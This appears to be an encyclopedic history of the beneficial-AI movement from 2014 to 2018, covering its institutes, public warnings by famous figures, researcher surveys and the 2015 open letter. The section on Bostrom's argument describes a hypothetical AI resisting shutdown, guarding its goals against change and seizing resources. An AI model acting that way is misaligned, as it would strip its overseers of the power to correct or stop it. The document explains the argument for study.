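# Organisations, open letters and leaders in the movement for beneficial AI, 2014 to 2018

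## The field in 2014: terms, institutes and people

The movement for beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) was a loose network of research institutes, companies, campaigns and well-known individuals who brought the risks of AI into public debate and onto government agendas between 2014 and 2018. Its members had no common programme. Some wanted research on how to keep very capable future machines under human control. Others wanted a treaty against certain weapons, or limits on software that companies, police forces and armies already used. Most of the organisations were new in 2014, and the few older ones had worked for years on the margins of academia.

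### The main terms

The AI systems of 2014 were narrow, so a program that recognised speech could not drive a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Chess computers had been beating world champions since 1997, but they met neither definition because they could only play chess.

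The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). His definition, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It therefore includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide totalitarian state that could never be overthrown.

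Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, says it turned to this problem between 2000 and 2003, more than a decade before the term arrived. In 2014 people still spoke of "friendly AI" or, as Bostrom did, of "the control problem".

"Beneficial AI" was the movement's name for AI that does what people want and benefits society broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter, says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". According to the letter, AI research had until then concentrated on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose, and the signatories wanted benefit to society to become a research subject in itself. People could use the phrase without taking a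 view on superintelligence, which made it useful to a coalition whose members disagreed about that.

### From the AAAI panel to AlphaGo

The AI profession had examined these questions once before. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

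The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panelists were equally sceptical about a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested a campaign to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It also saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a definition of "intelligence explosion" precise enough to study.

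Two other subgroups dealt with nearer-term matters. One considered privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, and how criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make malicious software more effective. The other considered legal liability, medical decisions, weapons targeting and machines that simulate emotion. The panel thus treated as one subject concerns that later split into two agendas, each with its own organisations. The long-term agenda addressed risks from future and far more capable AI, and the present-harms agenda addressed damage done by AI already in use.

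Much of the panel's calm came from its view of how fast AI was advancing. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden breakthrough, whereas Horvitz and Selman described a field in steady progress, whose own scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. In the slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

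This change came from deep learning. A deep-learning system is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple computing units arranged in many layers. To make a network recognise cats, programmers show it labelled pictures instead of writing rules. After each error, a procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, until the network labels new pictures correctly. The idea was decades old, but researchers had lacked the data and computing power it needed. By 2012 they could get enough pictures from the internet and enough computing power from graphics chips. That year a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, the leading image-recognition contest, and it missed the right label in about 15% of cases, against 26% for the runner-up.

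By 2014 the results extended well beyond images. The Future of Life Institute letter lists recent successes in speech recognition, machine translation, self-driving vehicles, walking robots and question answering. According to the letter, once a technique is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so companies fund more research, which brings further improvements. For example, a company with hundreds of millions of users may fund a research department to make its speech recogniser slightly more accurate, even though the improvement is of modest scientific interest.

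Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 showed how valuable such research had become. Press reports put the price at 400 million dollars or more. DeepMind, a London company, had few products, but its researchers said openly that they meant to build general intelligence, and they had a program that had learned to play several Atari video games from the screen images and the score. As part of the deal, Google also promised the founders an ethics board. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had thought such a victory was about ten years away. The match in Seoul drew a huge television audience. It revealed little about general intelligence, since AlphaGo could only play Go, but it gave the public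 a clear example of experts underestimating how fast AI was advancing.

The profession's attitude changed as its results did. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the project to the 2008–09 panel. At least eight of the panel's 25 participants, including both chairs, signed the open letter of January 2015.

### Bostrom's argument

The best-known statement of the long-term agenda was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Bostrom argued that a capable system pursues whatever goal it has, and that resources and continued existence are useful for most goals. A very powerful system with a badly chosen goal would therefore compete with people for resources and resist attempts to stop it.

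*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out the two theses on which this rests. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could be very good at all three and still have no final goal except computing more digits of pi. The thesis counters the comforting assumption that a machine clever enough to outwit people would also be wise enough to treat them well.

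According to the "instrumental convergence thesis", some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system can do more for its goal while it is running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a future version with another goal would stop working towards the present one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more matter and energy are also useful for almost any goal. A modest goal does not necessarily limit the resources a system would use. Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to keep checking the count, and it would never have a reason to stop as long as checking had no drawback and no better option existed.

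Together, the theses give the machine that computes pi a motive to gather resources without limit and to remove threats. People may be threats, and they are also made of usable matter. The machine cooperates with people only until it expects more digits from getting rid of them. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave once strong. The book adds the premise that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain so large a lead that nobody could oppose it.

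The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of mind and goal are possible and does not predict which ones engineers will build. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could value human welfare, and claims only that a simpler goal is probably easier to build in. Convergence also has limits, since a system may lose its motive to expand if it has rivals of similar strength or if acquiring new resources would use up more than it gained. The alarming conclusion therefore depends most on two further claims, that one system will become far more capable than everything else and that its designers will fail to give it the right goal. The AAAI panel had doubted the first, and the second was an open technical question on which the oldest of the institutes had chosen to focus.

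### The four institutes

By mid-2014, four organisations were working on existential risk from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the first in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now says that its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and that it discovered the alignment problem later. The founders did want to build such an AI themselves, but early sources show that they also wanted it to be safe. The mission on the institute's tax filings, quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* also finds an awareness of the risks in Yudkowsky's early writing.

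By 2014 MIRI had replaced that ambition with mathematical research on alignment, which it pursued through papers and workshops. Yudkowsky's essays had also given rise to LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI that became a meeting place for people with these concerns. The research fell short of MIRI's hopes, and its leaders lost confidence in 2020. From 2023 the institute moved much of its effort into public communication. It now holds that all AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. In its plans for 2026, MIRI (2025) asked its governance staff to work out how to halt the development of superintelligence and to engage policymakers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances while leaving existing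 safe applications in use.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with an initial term of three years. It brought philosophers together with mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to study what it called big-picture questions about civilisation, and tried to shield them from the pressures of academic careers. AI was one of its subjects, alongside pandemics, forecasting and human enhancement. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, ranks it among the "quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world". FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement attributes the closure to a long conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

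The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University began with a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype. The astronomer Martin Rees, author of a 2003 book on threats to civilisation, joined them. Sources give its starting date as 2011, 2012 or 2013 because, as *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* explained in 2013, the founders announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term money. They turned to FHI for help with the first grant applications. Tallinn later recalled, at an anniversary discussion summarised by CSER (2021), that the field had then lacked funding, talent and reputation; Cambridge's name helped with its reputation.

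CSER is still an active research centre, and it studies other subjects as well as AI. In November 2023 it became one of the founding centres of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The political scientist S.M. Amadae, whose research covers nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, has directed CSER since March 2025, according to the institute's *Sonja Amadae* page.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the newest of the four institutes and was more public-facing than the other three from the start. Its founders were Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. FLI's *Our history* dates its launch event, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to May 2014. Volunteers led by Krakovna ran it at first. Its stated mission is to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks and towards benefiting life, and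 it works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

FLI has since become a professional advocacy organisation that also makes grants, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as chief executive in 2026. Its demands have become stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 FLI circulated a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people had signed the call by 2026. In a September 2026 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Media room* page, its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

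Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, grew around these institutes and became a large source of money and staff for the long-term agenda. FHI counts effective altruism among the ideas it helped to start, and the *Timeline of AI safety* records closer ties between the movement and AI safety from 2013.

The circle was small, and its members held several roles at once. Tallinn helped to found two of the four institutes, and Bostrom ran a third and wrote the book that made their case. Some people connected to the institutes were far better known than the institutes themselves. CSER's advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, according to its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

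## Public warnings by Hawking, Musk and other famous figures

Between May 2014 and January 2015, Hawking, Musk and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates took the institutes' concerns to a far larger audience. Their best-known remarks were short replies to questions, with little supporting argument, and news outlets shortened them further. Their actual claims were usually narrower than the headlines.

### The statements of 2014 and 2015

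The series began on 1 May 2014 with an article in the British newspaper *The Independent*, prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. It was written by Hawking, Tegmark, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* argued that it would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history", to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The warning was about complacency, but the blog Strategic Study India ran the story under a headline stating that AI itself "Might Be Humanity's Worst Mistake".

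The article gave the benefits as much weight as the dangers, and suggested that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. It named autonomous weapons as a near-term problem and economic disruption as a medium-term one. For the longer term, it argued that no physical law prevents a machine from computing better than a brain, and that such a machine could then improve its own design. It said that the short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The article asked only for more research, and complained that hardly anyone outside CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI was doing it. Tegmark had co-founded FLI, and Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board. The biographical notes under the article mention neither connection.

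Musk joined in that August with a tweet that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Michael Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I*). On 24 October, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) aerospace symposium asked him about AI. Musk said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was "probably that", according to Salon (2014), which printed his full answer. The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) left out both "guess" and "probably".

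Musk went on to say that "we're summoning the demon", and the Washington Examiner (2014) put that phrase in its headline. In context, he was joking about overconfidence, describing a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon. The practical part of his answer attracted less notice. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) mentions a more cynical reading, that Musk spoke out, and later gave FLI 10 million dollars, to head off public hostility to a profitable technology. This reading is conjecture, and it fits poorly with his support for regulatory oversight.

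Hawking's most quoted sentence came in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, in reply to a question about the new software that helped him to speak by predicting his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". By "full" he meant a machine that could match or surpass people. He said it would redesign itself at an increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He also said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. The BBC left the word "full" out of its headline, and AFP (2014) compared the scenario with the *Terminator* films, in which machines wage war on people, although Hawking had not described a war. Brigitte Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) quotes a later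 remark of his from the British press: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence".

Gates spoke last and most cautiously, in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015. He expected machines to take over many jobs first without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, but he thought that a few decades later their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) rightly calls this "a little more circumspect" than Musk. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, an essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that dismisses true AI as utterly implausible, is less careful. It quotes Hawking on the end of the human race and adds that Gates "was of the same view", although Gates had said nothing about extinction.

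### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg

Musk raised AI regulation again on 15 July 2017, when he told the US National Governors Association that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. He argued that governments normally regulate an industry after it has done harm and people have complained for years, which would be too late for AI. He wanted officials to learn what the technology could do before writing rules. Much of the coverage led with his remark that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street.

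The philosopher Don Howard opened a reply with the words "Elon Musk is wrong". In *Apocalyptomania*, Howard objected that people who give such warnings rarely spell out the argument. That is a fair complaint about the famous speakers, who made the argument in a few sentences, but much less fair to Bostrom, who had written a book on it.

Eight days after the governors' meeting, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk during a live broadcast. Zuckerberg said he could not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to improve people's lives within five to ten years, and said that arguing against it meant arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had discussed the matter with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited".

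The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg drew press attention, but they were mostly discussing different things. Zuckerberg was defending the products of the coming decade, while Musk, whose own cars relied on AI, had asked for oversight because of what might come later. A person could accept everything Zuckerberg said about cars and hospitals and still want that oversight. Neither man explained why very capable systems would or would not stay under control.

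### Galanos's study of "expanding experts"

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, asks why the public should listen to such people about AI. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", meaning people with undeniable expertise in one field who make pronouncements on another. Galanos compares their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 with policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States, and concludes that the statements affected the documents while AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends bringing specialists into policymaking.

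Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, starts the chronology with two technical successes. IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest a year later. In this account, Bostrom's book came next, followed by the warnings from Hawking, Musk, Gates and Tegmark, but the *Independent* article appeared about two months before the book. By 2016, proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking by name. Galanos suggests that the alarm may have helped the industry, and cites marketing research in which bad publicity raised sales of little-known products by making people aware of them.

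A British parliamentary hearing only partly supports this account. On 24 May 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry into robotics and AI. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), shows that the chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoted Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" in her first question. A remark he had made off the cuff at an aerospace event nineteen months earlier had thus helped to frame a parliamentary inquiry. But the people who answered her were specialists. Nick Jennings, of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told her that general AI was "an extremely long way away", and Stephen Muggleton spoke for AAAI. FHI, CSER and FLI had also sent written evidence, so the committee did not depend on celebrities to learn about existential risk.

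Citations of this kind show that policymakers had heard the warnings, but not that the warnings changed policy. AlphaGo's victory two months before the hearing and investment in deep learning gave governments other reasons to take up AI, and the same advances had prompted some of the warnings. Evidence of influence would have to come from drafts or from the officials who wrote the documents, whereas Galanos's 25 interviews for the 2023 thesis were with AI specialists. Galanos also remarks that governments now treat AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. If so, the famous speakers helped to put AI on the agenda but had much less effect on what governments then decided.

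Press coverage also fits a slower process. Nerlich searched a news database and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and existential risk. British newspapers mentioned Musk more often from 2015, but coverage rose markedly only from around 2017. Nerlich attributes the rise mainly to progress in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms.

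Galanos's list of famous names also omits Russell, who signed the *Independent* article and whose expertise in AI nobody disputed. In 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded to journalists who observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, quoted the same few sceptics from the field, and stopped there. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, his post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed AI researchers who had raised the issue, some of them from the very beginning. Galanos does acknowledge one such precedent, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about learning machines in 1950. Since then, Galanos sees a shift from insiders warning about their own creations to outsiders commenting on other people's.

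That is a reasonable description of whom newspapers quoted in 2014, but it fails as an objection to the argument, because Russell made the same argument. Better credentials would not have ended the dispute about authority either. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examined 31 texts by influential commentators on AI, including leading computer scientists. They found that these writers, too, made claims about the future that went beyond the evidence and left less room for democratic choice.

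### The dispute in *MIT Technology Review*

If the famous speakers were outsiders, the obvious remedy was to ask the insiders. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, did so in 2016. He already doubted that machines were close to human intelligence. His institute had offered 50,000 dollars for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a school science test for 13- and 14-year-olds, and none of the thousands of teams that entered scored above 60%, as Etzioni told Inverse. (Three years later the institute's own program, Aristo, answered more than 90% of such questions correctly, leaving out those with diagrams.)

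The survey's only question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. In March 2016 AAAI sent the survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers elected for sustained contributions to the field, and 80 replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

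Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reached this conclusion by combining the respondents who put superintelligence more than 25 years away with those who ruled it out, about 92.5% in total. He regarded anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon.

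Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had received the questionnaire and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning of the risk among those who saw none. Bostrom could have given the same answer, since he wrote in his book that its argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the experts' typical forecasts gave too little weight to late dates.

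The date of an event is separate from the danger it poses. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in 40 years would answer "more than 25 years" and still be predicting a disaster. The date does affect how much time remains to prepare. If superintelligence is 40 years away and learning to control it takes 30 years of research, the work has to start within 10 years, and waiting until the machines are close would fail. "More than 25 years" also covers both 26 years and 500. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning with ignoring climate change because its worst effects lie decades ahead.

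Even if superintelligence is far off, that is a reason to wait only if nobody can do useful work on the problem yet. Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher, had compared worrying about evil superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On this view, research into controlling machines that nobody knows how to build would be largely wasted. This is a serious objection, but it concerns how much progress is possible now, which Etzioni's question did not cover either.

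Dafoe and Russell also responded to the complaint, which Zuckerberg would repeat the next summer, that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. They said that an engineer who studies nuclear meltdowns isn't overlooking the value of cheap electricity. They also used an example from nuclear physics to warn about confident forecasts. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

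They cited the survey that Bostrom had used as evidence of what experts thought of the danger. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran it in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. One group surveyed was the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The two surveys roughly agreed on timing, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also put an even chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away.

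Dafoe and Russell argued more convincingly than Etzioni about what his data meant, but their own evidence was weak. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers had replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. Other groups in the survey came from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, whose participants were likely to take the subject seriously. Galanos, in *AI hype and experts* (2019), called the book's data "suspicious" in terms of expertise. Dafoe and Russell also observed that Etzioni could have written a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would have overstated the result too, because his form did not offer "perhaps" as an answer.

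In a conciliatory response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and he left the remaining differences to be resolved over time.

### Larger surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was already running a better survey with colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Slate Star Codex noted that these respondents were a fairer cross-section of the field than Bostrom's sample. Grace's team also asked about timing and danger in separate questions, which Etzioni had not done. They repeated the survey in 2022 and extended it to six publication venues in October 2023.

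| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median year for an even chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 48% | 70% |

The dates in the table depend heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 some respondents were asked when machines could do every job, rather than every task, and their median date was more than 70 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. Respondents also disagreed widely, yet more than half thought their own view differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

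The typical machine-learning researcher surveyed in 2016 thought catastrophe unlikely but gave it a 5% chance, the median response. The median had barely changed by 2023, when, as Scher and colleagues report, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. These percentages are opinions, and researchers who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at forecasting its effects. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Even so, the results contradict the headline on Etzioni's article.

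Opinion may have shifted again since October 2023, given how fast AI has advanced. By then, the warnings were clearly coming from different people. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team of 2012, and Yoshua Bengio, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that politicians took the statement as the uniform view of experts, although the field was deeply divided. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who did not sign and has repeatedly dismissed the danger.

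## The Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 open letter

The 2015 open letter on AI research came out of a private meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought together people who were building AI and people who were warning about it. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all signed the letter that January, as did Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

### The meeting in San Juan

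The meeting, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the 11 members of the scientific organising committee. They included DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and both chairs of the 2008–09 AAAI panel. Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig of Google, were also members. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee, so invited AI researchers could see that leading figures in their own field were behind the meeting.

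Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and CSER provided money and organisational help. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, describes Tallinn as the funder. The organisers invited no reporters and applied the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that about 70 people attended and that the organisers would not supply a complete list. FLI has since published the programme, a group photograph with names, and slides from 13 of the 17 talks, but not Musk's or Hassabis's. The biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) cover a hedge-fund partner, a moral psychologist and a manager from Google's public-policy team as well as the AI researchers.

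On Saturday morning one speaker introduced each of the four themes, and each theme then had a three-hour session. The economists went first and discussed how to gain the wealth that AI might bring without harming workers. On Sunday morning Hassabis and two other speakers discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The organisers had asked them to leave machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke there, and Yudkowsky and Legg joined the panel. Monday's session on law and ethics covered liability for accidents, criminal uses of AI and military systems.

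The conference gave jobs and law as much time as human-level AI and the intelligence explosion. The main sessions did not run in parallel, so labour economists could hear Bostrom and people from MIRI could hear the lawyers. The near-term topics on the programme did not include biased algorithms or government surveillance, which later became central to the present-harms agenda.

Participants came away with different impressions. Nate Soares of MIRI had arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), which MIRI published the day before it opened a fundraising drive, Soares reported "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and called the conference the turning point for the field. Selman, who had spoken in the same session as Bostrom, told Popular Science within days of the conference that an AI takeover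 was "not that big of a worry for us". Both statements can be true if participants agreed on the need for research but not on the size of the danger.

### A letter that nearly everyone could sign

The letter is a few paragraphs long. Its signatories said that AI was advancing steadily, that its benefits could be huge and that ending disease and poverty was not unthinkable. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down, and they proposed no law or ban. The letter does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk", and its only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

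The letter's firmest statement is that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and even this leaves open who "we" are. A company, its customers and the people its software affects could all have signed the letter, even if they wanted different things.

This helps to explain who signed. Even a sceptic like Etzioni had little reason not to. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld, who also signed, had warned that society would reject autonomous software unless researchers could make it safe. LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory and Hassabis ran DeepMind, and the letter did not limit what either could build. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, signed early even though he thought that an AI able to threaten society was probably 30 or 40 years away and that autonomous weapons and the future of work were more urgent. He set out these views in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit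 society, not create threats*.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave up strong language, but in return the letter linked to a paper on research priorities that treated self-improving machines and resistance to shutdown as proper subjects for computer science and cited MIRI's work at length. A mild letter signed by the AAAI president probably helped MIRI more than a stark one signed only by the usual people would have.

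The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers wanted more work on reliable AI. Because support was so broad, they are weak evidence that those researchers feared catastrophe. Etzioni signed the letter, and his 2016 attack on the warnings did not contradict it.

Newspapers and websites nevertheless presented the letter as an alarm. CNET ran *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* reversed the letter's meaning, since the signatories had asked for more research. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) carried a picture of a Terminator robot. The French news agency AFP's headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), was much more accurate.

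Popular Science pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. Selman told the magazine that he and his colleagues had hoped to calm public fears and to raise more immediate problems, such as mortgage software that breaks the law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

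The headlines were wrong about the letter's text, but they did reflect the views of several people behind it. The reporters had some excuse, given what Hawking and Musk had said in the previous months. Days later, Musk announced a large gift to FLI with a video in which he spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. Popular Science then added a note to its article admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

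### Dates and signature counts

FLI released the letter on Sunday 11 January 2015. CSER's notice and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) both carry that date, and much of the press coverage followed on 12 January. FLI's page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, almost certainly the day staff loaded it onto a new version of the website. The institute's announcement of research grants, made on 1 July, has the same October date, and its page about the January conference is dated 12 October.

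Reported totals of signatories differ because people kept signing the letter. CSER counted over 70 at release, mostly AI scientists and safety researchers. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) put the number at "hundreds" on 14 January, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* gave more than 4,000 as of 18 January. AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, printed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter in its Winter 2015 issue and put the total at nearly 7,000. The text on FLI's website gives "over 8,000", while the counter above it stood at 11,251 in 2026. Many later signatories were not AI specialists, and the journal's editor mentioned artists, filmmakers and health workers.

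### The research priorities paper

The paper attached to the letter gave the details. It lists the Future of Life Institute's research priorities in two parts, short-term and long-term. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI wrote it, with comments from people who had attended the San Juan conference.

The short-term part begins with economics, including the order in which machines will take over different jobs and whether people can live well without work. The paper suggests studying groups that never needed to work for their security, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar. Its main legal example is the driverless car. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and receive no thanks for the 20,000 they prevented, because nobody can tell who would otherwise have died.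 Liability law could therefore discourage a machine that saves lives. This part also covers privacy and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work in practice.

The paper sets out four problems for computer science, three of them phrased as an engineer's question. The first is verification ("Did I build the system right?"). Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, as one team did for seL4, the core of an operating system. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For an operating system, φ describes a processor, which its designers know exactly, but for a robot it has to describe a street or a kitchen, which nobody can describe completely.

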